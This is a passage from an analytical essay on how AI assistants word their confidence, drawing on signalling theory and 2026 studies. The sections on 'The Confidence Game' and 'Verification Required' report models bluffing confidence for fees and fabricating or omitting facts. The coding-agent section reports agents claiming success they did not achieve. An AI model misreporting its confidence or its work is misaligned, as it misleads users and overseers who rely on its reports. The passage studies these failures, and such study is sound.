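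The speaker gains nothing by exaggerating, but would do worse if it stopped. Its total loss is 0.03, of which 0.02 is the penalty for lying. If it said 0.3, the listener would believe 0.1 and the loss would be 0.09. If it said 0.6, the listener would believe 0.4, as the speaker wished, but the penalty for the bigger lie would be 0.045. An honest speaker among exaggerators has the same difficulty being understood, but that is a separate problem.

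This equilibrium produces a steady bias that users can correct for, which is what the optimists about learning need. The bias stays steady because larger lies are worse for the speaker, who therefore has a reason to stop at a particular exaggeration.

Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, found that credulous listeners can have the same effect even if lying carries no penalty. Suppose one speaker addresses a crowd and cares about the average response. Some listeners believe the literal words, and the rest know the speaker's habits. In equilibrium the speaker exaggerates by *b* divided by the credulous share, which makes the crowd's average belief exactly what the speaker wants.

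| Share of users who are credulous | Assistant says when the true chance of error is 30% | Credulous users believe | Informed users believe | Average belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40% | 40% | – | 40% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 30% | 40% |
| 20% | 80% | 80% | 30% | 40% |

The informed users undo the inflation completely. The credulous ones are misled, and each is misled more as their numbers shrink, because the speaker has fewer people to influence in order to move the average. If that applied to AI assistants, teaching some users to discount hedges would make the wording worse for everyone else.

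Informed users benefit from credulous ones, because without them the speaker would face only people who discount everything it says. Ottaviani and Squintani (2006), in *Naive audience and communication bias*, modelled a single listener who might be naive. They found that the speaker's inflated messages conveyed more information than they would if the listener were certain to be strategic.

Some stock analysts work for firms that also sell services to the companies they rate. Kartik and colleagues conclude that separating the two businesses would protect naive investors, while informed investors can already decode the recommendations. By the same reasoning, reducing a developer's incentive to distort the confidence its AI expresses should help most where users take the wording at face value, as most users did in the experiments on reading AI confidence.

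### Why the strongest words run together

All of this assumes that the assistant can always choose a stronger hedge. But a chance of error can't exceed 100%, and ordinary language runs out of hedges before that. In the example where a fifth of users are credulous, the assistant adds 50 points to every figure. It can say 80% when the true chance of error is 30%, but when the true chance is above 50%, it would have to claim more than 100%, so it has to give all of those answers the same strongest hedge.

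Kartik showed that this happens on any scale with a top, however much speakers lose by lying. Listeners can still tell apart speakers at the low end, but those at the high end collect into one or a few broad groups that make the highest claims. The group at the top is small and the language is close to literal when speakers lose a lot by lying, but most speakers end up in that group when they lose almost nothing. The same pressure can therefore produce both the correctable shift at the low end of the scale and the uncorrectable blur at the top.

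How much this harms the seller depends on the chance of error at which the group begins. If the group holds only answers with more than a 50% chance of error, she should check them all anyway and loses nothing. An assistant that exaggerates its certainty does more damage. If it calls every answer with less than a 50% chance of error "certain", the "certain" group mixes answers she can safely use with ones she should check.

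Some speakers care mainly about looking knowledgeable. *Professional advice* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2005) models an expert whose audience later compares the advice with what happened and judges how well informed the expert was. In equilibrium, this expert effectively uses no more than two messages. The choice between hedging an answer and leaving it plain also amounts to two messages, and the seller needs only two if the line between them is in the right place.

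### Building credibility and spending it

Most users deal with the same assistant many times, and a speaker who is caught lying may not be believed the next time. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, considered a listener who can judge the speaker's motives only by what the speaker does. A speaker becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information. Such a reputation can sustain a long relationship without a contract, but the speaker may at some point gain more by deceiving the listener than by keeping the reputation.

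A good record is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. After a year of sound postage advice from her assistant, the seller still can't tell whether it would be equally candid about a carrier that pays the assistant's developer for customers. Participants in the learning experiments never faced this problem because their advisers kept the same habits throughout.

### The Confidence Game

*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) applies these ideas to an AI agent that earns a fee each time someone uses it. In each round, a user can do a task herself, which always works but takes effort, or pay the agent to do it, which costs less but may fail. The agent observes whether the task is easy or hard for it and reports high or low confidence. The user then decides whether to delegate, and she sees how well the agent performs only if she delegates.

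Suppose, with invented numbers, that a finished task is worth 10 to her, doing it herself costs 4, and the agent's fee is 1. She does better by delegating if the agent's chance of success is above 70%. If it succeeds on 90% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones, she should delegate the easy ones and do the hard ones herself.

She doesn't know what kind of agent she has. Honest agents always report truthfully, while strategic ones report whatever brings in the most fees. Some agents are also more able, so more of their tasks are easy. She therefore learns about both honesty and ability from each result, and can attribute a failure to dishonesty, lack of ability or bad luck.

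In the last round, strategic agents have no future fees to protect, so they report high confidence on every task. If 60% of tasks are easy and half the agents are strategic, about 78% of tasks with a high-confidence report will succeed, and the user should still delegate them. If only half of tasks are easy and four fifths of agents are strategic, the figure falls to 68%. The user should then do every task herself, so even an honest agent's reports no longer affect her decision.

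Arghal and colleagues proved that strategic agents won't consistently report honestly in earlier rounds, even with reputations to protect. If they did, and the user believed it, she would take every high report to mean an easy task. Since easy tasks sometimes fail, she would put any failure down to bad luck. A strategic agent would then have a reason to lie, because it could claim high confidence on a hard task, collect the fee, and lose no trust if it failed.

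How often a strategic agent bluffs depends on how much the user trusts it. If its reputation would survive a failure, it bluffs on every hard task, however much it cares about future work. If it would lose the next fee after one failure, it bluffs on every hard task only if today's fee matters enough to it. Otherwise it bluffs on some hard tasks, and more often when the user trusts it more, because she is then more willing to forgive a failure.

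The agent also has a motive to understate its confidence, since a user who does the task herself will never see the agent fail. But this helps the agent only if she treats a low report as at least as good a sign as a high one, which she will do only if she believes that honest agents are in the minority. In this game, then, an agent has a strong reason to overstate its confidence and little reason to hedge too much.

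Next, Arghal and colleagues gave a language model the agent's role and its true chance of success on each task, so misreporting could not be an honest mistake. They tested 100 combinations of user trust and weight on future fees. On average, the model reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. It almost never understated its chances, and reported high confidence on 98% of the easy tasks.

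It bluffed less than the theory predicted, apparently because it underestimated the user's trust. Where the best strategy was to bluff every time, it bluffed on only 72% of hard tasks. On average, it put the chance that she would delegate after a high report at 68%, when she was certain to. It chose the report with the higher payoff, by its own estimates, 95% of the time.

The distortion also appeared with real multiple-choice maths questions, where the model had to judge its own chances. Asked directly outside the game, it gave an average confidence of 82% and got 73% of the questions right. Inside the game, its overconfidence rose from about 10 percentage points to 19. Its confidence also became a worse guide to which answers were right, as the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers shrank from 28.5 points to 13.9. When the model stated at least 90% confidence, it was right 87%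 of the time outside the game and 74% inside it.

Finally, Arghal and colleagues calculated how much a user would lose from this over two rounds, as a share of what she would gain by using an honest agent instead of doing everything herself. A user who took the model's reports at face value lost 68% of that gain. Of this loss, 71% was due to information that the reports no longer contained, which no listener could recover. A user who knew the model's reporting habits exactly would therefore still lose about 48% of the gain.

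This user was a formula and no people took part, so the figures don't show how much real users would lose or how quickly they would catch on. They do limit the optimistic view, because most of the loss remains even when the user weighs evidence perfectly. The unrecoverable share rose from 59% when the user had little trust in the agent's honesty to 95% when trust was high, because a user with good reason to trust the agent gains little from being more sceptical.

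Greater ability partly made up for dishonesty. When all the agents were strategic, believing their reports left a user worse off than having no agent, unless at least 64% of the agents were able. Even when all of them were able, she lost 36% of the gain that honest reports would have brought.

The game resembles handing a whole job to an AI, except that it assumes the user sees at once whether the job succeeded. A final report can hide a failure, as with the coding agents that left files unopened. The game fits the seller's questions less well, because she learns whether the assistant was right when she looks up a hedged answer, while a user in the game who acts on a low report learns nothing about the agent.

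### Language models as advisers with other interests

In a different test, models told listeners nearly everything. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) put eight language models in the speaker's role in Sobel and Crawford's game. Each model saw the true number, its own bias and its payoff rule, then sent a short message.

In theory, a bias of 0.12 allows only two messages. The models instead stated the true number plus their bias, so if the number was 0.40, they would typically say 0.52. A listener who knows the bias can subtract it to recover the true number. On a scale where 1 means the messages reveal everything, the models' messages scored between 0.82 and 0.96 across the different biases, compared with 0.18 to 0.53 for the best equilibrium. Telling the models to maximise their payoff or stressing honesty made very little difference.

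Hasani Balyani and colleagues call this excess truthfulness, but that description fits only for a listener who can decode the models' statements. The statements were literally false, and a listener who believed them would be misled by the full amount of the bias. Kartik notes that experiments with people have often found a similar result, with speakers revealing more than the theory predicts.

The result also doesn't show that the models would pass up a profitable deception. The listener was a statistical program fitted to the messages each model had sent, so it corrected for any steady exaggeration. Against that listener, at a bias of 0.12, the speaker's average loss was 0.014 when it revealed everything and would have been about 0.050 under the vaguer two-message equilibrium. Some of the models could have been vague in this way, because when the researchers told them how many intervals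 to use, the best one stated a correct interval in 84% to 99% of its messages.

Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026), in *Verification Required*, found more deception in a game where deceiving could benefit the sender. The sender was a model acting for a job applicant, a patient making an insurance claim, or someone selling a used car. A second model had to work out the truth and could pay to verify some of the sender's statements. The sender paid a small cost for each statement and a penalty if a check exposed a lie.

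The researchers then reran one pairing, with Grok 4.1 Fast as the sender and GPT-5 mini as the receiver, under different rules. When the sender could claim anything without penalty and the receiver could check nothing, fabrication and exaggeration rose sharply. The receiver judged the facts less accurately and became more suspicious. When the receiver could check whether anything the sender mentioned was true, fabrication nearly disappeared, but the sender began leaving out unfavourable facts.

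That comparison covers only one pair of models, and others may behave differently. In the main game, GPT-4.1 mini as the sender did not invent or exaggerate anything, but it left out a great deal. Omission is worth watching for in assistants because an answer with no hedge leaves out the doubt without stating anything false.

The models exaggerated in all three tests, so the results agree more than their headlines suggest. In Hasani Balyani and colleagues' test, the speaker had an incentive to make the listener's estimate a little too high and could say any number, so exaggerating didn't change the order of the messages. In the Confidence Game, the agent had an incentive to get the same decision every time and had only two reports to choose from, so it exaggerated by giving hard tasks the report meant for easy ones. Mahmud and colleagues also found that the chance of being caught affects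 whether a model invents things or only leaves them out.

### Where such incentives could come from

In each of these games, the researchers told the model what it stood to gain. Ordinary assistants receive no fee for a persuasive answer, so if they distort their confidence for similar reasons, the incentive must come from training.

An assistant's incentive to avoid hedging may come from the people who rate answers. Developers commonly ask raters to choose the better of two answers, train a reward model to predict those choices, and then train the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for a bias against uncertainty in datasets of such choices. Expressions of doubt appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. In direct comparisons, raters chose doubtful wording 9% less often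 than plain wording. They also slightly preferred plain wording to emphatic wording.

A publicly available reward model trained on such data showed a much stronger effect. Zhou and colleagues had it score only the opening words of replies to questions about capital cities. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and doubtful ones −1.86. The language models' own wording showed the same tendency. Versions of GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 from before this kind of training produced expressions of doubt more often than certainty, and versions from after it produced expressions of certainty more often.

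The raters may have had a good reason to reject hedged answers. When Zhou and colleagues prompted models to express their confidence, the doubtful answers were right 32% of the time and the emphatic ones 53%. If the texts in the datasets were similar, some raters who rejected a hedged answer were rejecting a worse one. But the capital-city test gave the reward model no answers to judge, so its scores could reflect only the wording. A mild and partly sensible preference among raters could in this way become a strong penalty on expressing doubt.

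A penalty for hedging makes assistants sound more certain even if nobody rewards emphatic claims. In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, users relied on plain statements about 90% of the time, as often as on emphatic ones. An assistant that drops "I'm not sure" therefore gains nearly as much trust as it would by saying "I'm certain".

The same experiments suggest that this harms users for some time afterwards. In 50 rounds with feedback, one group met five confident wrong answers among the first 20 questions, and another met five hesitant right ones. After those 20 questions, all the wording was accurate, and the first group scored 86% and the second 98%. These figures are rough because each group had only 25 people, but they suggest a harm that a rater comparing two single answers would never see.

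Tests provide another incentive. Most exams for language models have given one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of being right then scores 0.2 points on average by guessing and zero by admitting ignorance, so developers who select for high scores will select for guessing. OpenAI made this argument in a 2025 analysis. If exams deducted three points for a wrong answer, guessing would raise the average score only when the chance of being right was above 75%.

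Zhou and colleagues tested models from 2023, which are long out of date, and OpenAI has since instructed models in its Model Spec to express doubt where it matters to the user. But measurements from 2026 still point to overconfidence. The model in the Confidence Game was overconfident before it could earn a fee, and the open-weight models that Sadi and colleagues tested gave most of their wrong answers without hedging.

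None of this explains why assistants also attach so many standard cautions, but fear of blame might. Like people who hedge to protect themselves, a developer whose assistant always recommends a professional can point to that advice when an answer goes wrong. Both pressures could act on the same assistant, with raters discouraging doubt about a particular answer and the fear of blame favouring a caution on every answer. The seller would then get many disclaimers and few hedges, which is the combination that helps her least.

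### Which results need a speaker with goals of its own

Some of these results apply to language models even if the models don't scheme. Pooling at the top of a scale requires only steady pressure towards stronger words and a limited supply of them. Tests that reward guessing involve no listener to deceive. Ottaviani and Sørensen's expert fairly describes any system that training has selected for seeming well informed, whether or not the system cares how it seems.

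Crawford and Sobel's game also requires the speaker to respond to how listeners interpret its messages. If the seller starts to ignore an assistant's hedges, the assistant doesn't strengthen them partway through the conversation. Its developer might strengthen them in the next version, though, if complaints or usage figures showed that the old wording no longer worked. Exaggeration and discounting could then escalate over years, with the developer as the strategic player and each version of the model as one of its messages.

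Sobel's theory of credibility and the parts of the Confidence Game in which an agent weighs today's fee against tomorrow's apply only if the speaker plans ahead and knows how much the user trusts it. The experiment shows that a current model can do this, though rather imperfectly, when a prompt sets out the payoffs, but it doesn't show that assistants do it without such a prompt.

But honesty can unravel in this way without any planning. Suppose a developer compares two versions of an agent and keeps the one whose offers users accept more often. One version reports its doubts, while the other sounds sure even about hard tasks. Users treat the second version's failures as bad luck, at least for a while, so its acceptance rate is higher and the developer keeps it. Nobody intended to deceive anyone, and the agent may have no information about how its confidence affects acceptance.

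The seller's problem would be the same in either case, but the remedies differ. If training pressure is the cause, developers can change what raters see, how tests score an admission of ignorance, or whether acceptance counts as success. If a company has told the model to pursue fees, better calibration won't help, since the model in the Confidence Game misreported even when it had the right figure.

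## Whether the hedges of current models track their errors

How much users gain from discounting a model's hedges depends on whether those hedges fall on the answers it gets wrong. If a model hedges too much but still hedges more on answers that are more likely to be wrong, users can learn from experience to correct for it, as psychologists who study advice expect. If it hedges equally on right and wrong answers, users have nothing to learn from the hedges and should sensibly ignore them, and those who take the wording at face value lose the most.

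Many published measurements don't show whether a model's hedges track its errors, because they report calibration but not discrimination, which is how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A user could correct for poor calibration herself, but not for poor discrimination. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) gives each model's accuracy, calibration and Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Claude Opus 4.6 was right 76% of the time and had a Brier score of 0.103. If it had stated 76% for every answer, it would have been perfectly calibrated but had a worse score of 0.182 (0.76 × 0.24), so its confidence must have separated right answers from wrong ones to some extent. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was right 55% of the time and scored 0.367, worse than the 0.247 it would have scored by always stating 55%. Its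 confidence may still have ranked its answers well, because overconfidence alone could produce that score.

### Hedges that nobody asked for

Users mostly see the hedges that a model adds without prompting, and these are a poor guide to whether an answer is wrong. The five models that Sadi and colleagues tested (Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-Next-80B and Nemotron 3 Super) hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Gemma 4 left 61% of its wrong answers unhedged, and Nemotron left 83%.

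The researchers also removed a key detail from questions, so that one about Geronimo became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification on about a third of these prompts. When they answered anyway, their error rate rose from 39% to 52%, but they hedged their wrong answers about as often as before (27% against 22%, a difference that could be chance). They mentioned the missing context or said whom they had assumed the question was about in only 27 of 471 answers.

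On specialist questions, a model's hedges can be unrelated to its errors. *MRI-Eval* (2026) tests models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on MRI physics and scanner operation. Across 5,460 free-text answers from four models, hedging predicted errors no better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.50 for each model. Even a radiographer familiar with how these models hedge could not use the hedges to decide which answers to check.

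### What prompting and training change

*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) compared how models word their answers by default with how they word them when told to hedge if uncertain. A small program trained on human ratings turned each answer's wording into a confidence score. The table gives results on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions with short answers. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better.

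| Model | AUROC: default / told to hedge | Calibration error: default / told to hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.62 / 0.82 | 0.54 / 0.20 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.69 / 0.80 | 0.61 / 0.33 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.51 / 0.70 | 0.30 / 0.19 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.47 / 0.56 | 0.66 / 0.63 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 / 0.53 | 0.47 / 0.47 |

One sentence of instruction turned some models' nearly useless hedges into fairly good ones. These models evidently had information about their errors that their ordinary wording didn't convey. The instruction hardly changed GPT-5's hedges, although they improved when it reasoned for longer before answering. The AUROC figures count "I don't know" as zero confidence, so some of the gain may come from models declining to answer more often.

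Asking for a number doesn't reliably work better than asking for words. When Tao and colleagues had the models state their confidence from 0 to 100, GPT-5's AUROC on the same questions rose to 0.72, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell to 0.49. A user would need to know which model she was using to choose how to ask.

Training can make a model hedge better by default. Tao and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and measured how much the answers agreed. They then trained the model to word its answers more confidently when agreement was high and less confidently when it was low. On NQ-Open, a set of questions people had typed into Google, its AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.73. On SimpleQA it rose only from 0.48 to 0.58, and the model remained badly overconfident.

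Another approach edits the model's answers and leaves the model unchanged. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) estimate how confident an answer sounds, correct that figure, look up phrases that people read as expressing the corrected figure, and have a second model rewrite the answer with them. This improved calibration by up to 58%. The correction is a straight line on the log-odds scale, the same formula that Li and Steyvers used to describe what their participants learned, so the software does the recalibration for the user. But the correction can't separate a right answer from a wrong one if both originally sounded equally confident. That requires another source of information, such as whether the model gives the same answer when asked again, which Yeh and colleagues' method can also use.

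### Stated confidence in models from 2026

Much of the newer evidence comes from asking models to state their confidence as a number, so it shows more about what models could tell users than about what they do tell them. The results vary widely between tasks. In *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026), the AUROC of Claude Sonnet 4.6's stated confidence, which measures how well it separates right answers from wrong ones, ranged from 0.67 to 0.85 over three groups of tasks. Gemini 3.5 Flash ranged from 0.66 to 0.81. In one group, Claude had about half of Gemini's calibration error (0.075 against 0.159), but Gemini had the higher AUROC (0.75 against 0.67). A developer choosing on calibration would have picked Claude there, although Gemini's confidence was more useful to an informed user.

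Stated confidence tracked errors less well on mathematics problems. *When Words Fall Short* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.58 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.64 for GPT-5 mini and 0.69 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometry that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling. Its probabilities were inaccurate but still ranked the problems usefully, with an AUROC of 0.71, and users can correct for that kind of error.

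*Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) reports the best figure, a score of 0.92 for how well GPT-5's confidence tracked its errors. But GPT-5 got about 94% of the 108 medical questions right, so the score depends on its confidence in about six wrong answers. GPT-5.5 made no errors, so the same score could not be calculated for it.

Some new models give such high confidence ratings throughout that the number barely varies. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol rated its confidence between 90 and 100 out of 100 for almost all its answers. In one test, 123 answers in that band had an average stated confidence of 98.5, and 83% of them were right. Claude Fable 5's ratings were more spread out. Across models from six companies, 72% of wrong answers had a stated confidence of about 80 or more, and only 9% had less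 than 50.

### Whether a phrase keeps its meaning

Even a well-placed hedge is hard to learn if the model uses it differently from one day or topic to the next. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested 13 models on 11 sets of questions. For each phrase, such as "I think", they measured the model's confidence by how consistently it answered the same question when asked repeatedly. Within one set of questions, GPT-5's phrases had fairly steady meanings, and predicting its confidence from them gave an average error of 0.11. When Liu and Cohan applied those meanings to a different set, the average error rose to 0.26.

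Most models seemed to rank their phrases in much the same order from task to task, but much of this consistency came from the contrast between hedged and plain sentences. When Liu and Cohan left out the plain sentences, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. A user of these models would do better to note whether there is a hedge than to compare "probably" with "I believe". This loses little for the seller, who only has to decide whether to check. Consistency doesn't make a model correct, though, since it can give the same wrong answer every time.

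Random variation in wording seems to be a smaller problem for the strongest models. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, gave nine models sets of simulated probabilities and had them choose a phrase from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", repeating each request ten times. GPT-5.4 always chose the same phrase for the same input, and its phrases followed the probabilities almost perfectly. Most of the smaller models were fairly consistent but often used the phrases in the wrong order. So GPT-5.4 can put a known probability into words, but the experiment didn't test whether it can estimate the chance that its own answer is wrong.

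### When researchers chose where the hedges went

The experiment on hedge placement in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (September 2026) used recordings of a puzzle game. In the game, a person describes a piece and GPT-4.1 tries to pick it from 24 similar ones, but the person can't see its choice. The researchers showed the recordings to 210 people in Britain, who judged whether GPT-4.1 had the right piece and chose whether to carry on or step in. GPT-4.1 was right only 36% of the time.

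Each participant saw one of five versions, with 41 to 43 people per version. The first was the AI's original message, which often just repeated the instruction. The second added an exact description of the chosen piece. Two others also hedged that description, and the last showed the board.

| What participants saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% |
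| Exact description | 79% | 57% |
| Description, with hedges only on errors | 74% | 36% |
| Description, with hedges from the model's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% |
| Original message and the board | 65% | 30% |

With the original message, people accepted right and wrong moves equally often. The description alone helped a great deal, because people could compare it with what they had asked for. The researchers then used the correct answers to place hedges on about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. People accepted the hedged wrong moves significantly less often (34%, down from 59%), and the drop for right moves, from 79% to 74%, was not significant. People who saw these hedges decided about as well as people who could see the board.

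In the realistic version, the researchers had GPT-4.1 spread its belief over the 24 pieces and added a hedge whenever the spread was wide. Acceptance of the 29 wrong moves with these hedges fell from 57% to 41%, which was not significant. Acceptance of the 13 right moves with them fell from 87% to 49%, but the researchers report no significance test for that drop. Across all the right moves, acceptance fell by 18 points, which was also not significant. The researchers could not show that people were worse at telling right moves from wrong ones with these hedges than with the description alone, but people were clearly worse at it with them than with the perfectly placed hedges.

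The model's hedges were right 69% of the time, but random hedges would have been right about 64% of the time, because 64% of the moves were wrong. On the moves in the study, the model's belief predicted errors no better than chance (AUROC 0.50). The experiment therefore compared perfect hedges with nearly random ones, and it provides little evidence about hedges of middling quality. Newer models might produce such hedges. On the full set of recordings, the spread of GPT-5.5's belief predicted its errors with an AUROC of 0.66, compared with 0.55 for GPT-4.1.

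The researchers also found one reason why a model's uncertainty fails to track its errors. When they made instructions vaguer, the models became less certain, as they should. When they added look-alike pieces to the board, errors rose from 19% to 50% but uncertainty hardly changed, because the models often put their confidence in one look-alike instead of dividing it among several. A model's uncertainty can therefore reflect an unclear request without reflecting the chance that it has mistaken one thing for another. The seller's assistant could fail in the same way if it confused two similar battery rules.

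### Experts choosing between AI answers

Experienced quiz players also got little from confidence scores in Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), *AI, Take the Wheel*. In 24 matches, 23 players worked with 16 AI agents built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet by entrants to an open competition. On the bonus questions, a team gave its own answer, saw answers from two agents with confidence scores and explanations, then gave a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 43% of the time and their final answers 81%. A randomly chosen agent was right 59% of the time.

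Confidence scores contributed almost nothing to this. One researcher watched the recordings and noted the basis for each decision. When people and AI disagreed, decisions based on the agents' confidence scores were right 52.3% of the time, which is close to guessing, compared with 92.4% for those based on the players' own knowledge. Only 2.2% of decisions were based on the scores, so the first figure comes from few cases. On one question, the more confident agent was wrong. It was 93% confident that the element midway between boron and fluorine was carbon, while the other agent was 87% confident in the correct answer, nitrogen. The team had already said nitrogen and kept that answer.

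Part of the trouble is that different people built the agents, so a score of 93% from one might not mean the same as 93% from another. Even if each agent's scores ranked its own answers well, they could still have misled a team that compared two agents. Anyone who asks two assistants the same question and trusts the more confident one faces the same problem.

The players did learn to choose between agents. When the agents disagreed, players picked the right agent's answer 27% of the time at the start of the tournament and 88% by the end. They knew the agents only by nicknames, but they could see which ones had done well and read their explanations. An agent's agreement could still mislead them. When one agent backed a team's wrong first answer, the team failed to switch to an available right answer about 60% of the time.

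### Coding agents that report success

When an agent takes on a whole job, the user has to interpret its final report instead of a hedge. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 reports from real programming sessions with the record of what the agent had done. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports.

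They also classified 339 claims that agents had withdrawn after a developer objected, and 69% of these overstated success. The agents had often done real work. One merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done", but it had uploaded to the wrong place, so the developer's request was still pending. Another tested a plugin in isolation in an artificial setting and reported that it "should start normally", but the plugin hung as soon as the developer tried it. The "should" was a hedge of sorts, but the rest of the report assured the developer that the problem was solved.

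Admissions of failure are much more reliable than claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026) had coding agents build and improve other AI agents, then checked the coding agents' final reports against the record. The record contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion. It contradicted none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. Cheap-talk theory predicts this pattern when a speaker gains from sounding successful.

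A model may also submit work whether or not it has solved the task, so users can't treat submission as a sign of success. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites an analysis by Mehta of 1,750 runs on 50 tasks, in which one of four models submitted work every time and solved 44% of the tasks.

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected an agent or objected to its work. In 23% of these episodes, the agent had reported its own work inaccurately. The logs showed a resolution in 9% of all episodes. In 91% of those, the agent fixed the problem only after the developer objected, and in 3% it corrected itself unprompted. Complaints of all kinds became rarer between February 2025 and April 2026, but inaccurate reports made up a growing share. That growth was not significant within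 either of the two kinds of coding tool the researchers compared, so a shift from one kind to the other may explain part of it.

In the cases that Yang and colleagues traced, sorting out a false report took an average of 4.3 further messages from the developer (median 3) and 12.7 minutes of the agent's time (median 5.6). Developers expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these exchanges, compared with 18% in other sessions. Every case began with someone noticing the problem, so no one can tell from the logs how often a developer believed a false report and moved on.

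### What an informed user could get from today's hedges

The table compares these signals for an assistant that gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and a user who is willing to check 125. The second row applies the hedging rates that Sadi and colleagues measured and assumes they would hold for a more accurate assistant. The last two rows assume that confidence follows bell curves of equal width for right and wrong answers.

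| How she picks the 125 answers | Errors she finds |
|---|---|
| At random, or by hedges as uninformative as those in *MRI-Eval* | 12 or 13 |
| By unprompted hedges like those Sadi and colleagues measured | 25 |
| By stated confidence with an AUROC of 0.70 | about 31 |
| By stated confidence with an AUROC of 0.85 | about 53 |

Checking only the answers with ordinary hedges would double the number of errors a user finds per check, but three quarters of the errors would still be in the unhedged answers. The chance of error is 10% overall, 20% for hedged answers and 8.6% for unhedged ones. Hedges this weak should affect what she checks only if a missed error is between 5 and 12 times as bad as a check. Below that range she should check nothing, and above it she should check everything. The seller, whose errors cost a little over three times as much as a check, would be right to ignore the hedges.

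She could do better by asking the assistant to say when it is unsure. On short factual questions, that instruction brought Claude Sonnet 4 close to the best row of the table but barely helped GPT-5. On mathematics, she should expect results closer to the third row, or worse. On technical questions like those about MRI scanners, she should look up anything important, however sure the assistant sounds. If the assistant also has something to gain from her trust, as in the Confidence Game, its confidence may distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones less well than these tests suggest.

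With coding agents, she can generally believe an admission of failure but should verify a claim of success. A second AI can do much of the checking if it has the record of the agent's work as well as the agent's report. When Yang and colleagues simply asked GPT-6 Astra to find unfaithful claims, it caught 60% of them. When they gave it a procedure based on the kinds of false claim they had catalogued, it caught 87%, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful.

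## Whether users see enough outcomes to learn what a hedge means

The seller could make some use of today's hedges if she knew how often hedged and plain answers turn out wrong. Nobody tells her, so she has to work out both rates from experience. She must find out whether an answer was right while she still remembers how the assistant worded it, and she needs results for both hedged and plain answers. Li and Steyvers gave their participants all of this information in every round, but an ordinary user misses some of it because she chooses which answers to check.

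### How selective checking misleads

The second seller from the earlier example loses 15 units for each error she misses and should check any answer with more than a 20% chance of being wrong. Suppose her assistant hedges 30 of her 100 answers at random, so that hedged and plain answers are both wrong 22% of the time. She should ignore the hedges and check everything, but she treats the hedges as warnings and checks only those 30 answers.

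She finds six or seven errors among those 30 hedged answers. The 70 plain answers contain about 15 more, but she learns of an error there only if its consequences reach her, as happened with the loudspeaker parcel. If a third of them do, she sees five. She therefore sees errors in 22% of the hedged answers and 7% of the plain ones. The hedges seem to her to mark the less reliable answers, so she goes on trusting the plain ones, although 30 answers chosen at random would have contained about as many errors. If she had looked up 20 plain answers, she would have found about four errors and seen that plain answers were wrong about as often as hedged ones.

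A user who stops checking hedged answers sees few of the results that would show her that the hedges were worth heeding. Suppose an assistant's hedged answers are wrong half the time, as in the well-placed case, and she gives up on hedges once three checks in a row find no error. She has a 91% chance of giving up within 30 hedged answers, and still a 37% chance if she waits for five in a row. A user who happens to find several errors early on will overrate the hedges, but she keeps checking, so later results correct her. Mistaken distrust therefore lasts longer than mistaken trust, and some users will abandon good hedges even though they paid attention and reasoned sensibly from what they saw.

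Delay makes it harder to learn what a hedge means. By the time the parcel came back, the seller had asked dozens of other questions, and she would have had to search her old conversations to see how the assistant had worded its answer about batteries. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) studied a harder case, in which people played games with recommendations from several AI advisers at each decision. Its title suggests that people can blame the wrong adviser when the result comes late.

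### What people do after a hedge in ordinary use

People might still check often enough to learn. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, examined 489,283 exchanges to see how people responded to an assistant's answer. The exchanges came from conversations that people had shared publicly and from ChatGPT sessions whose users had opted in to the research.

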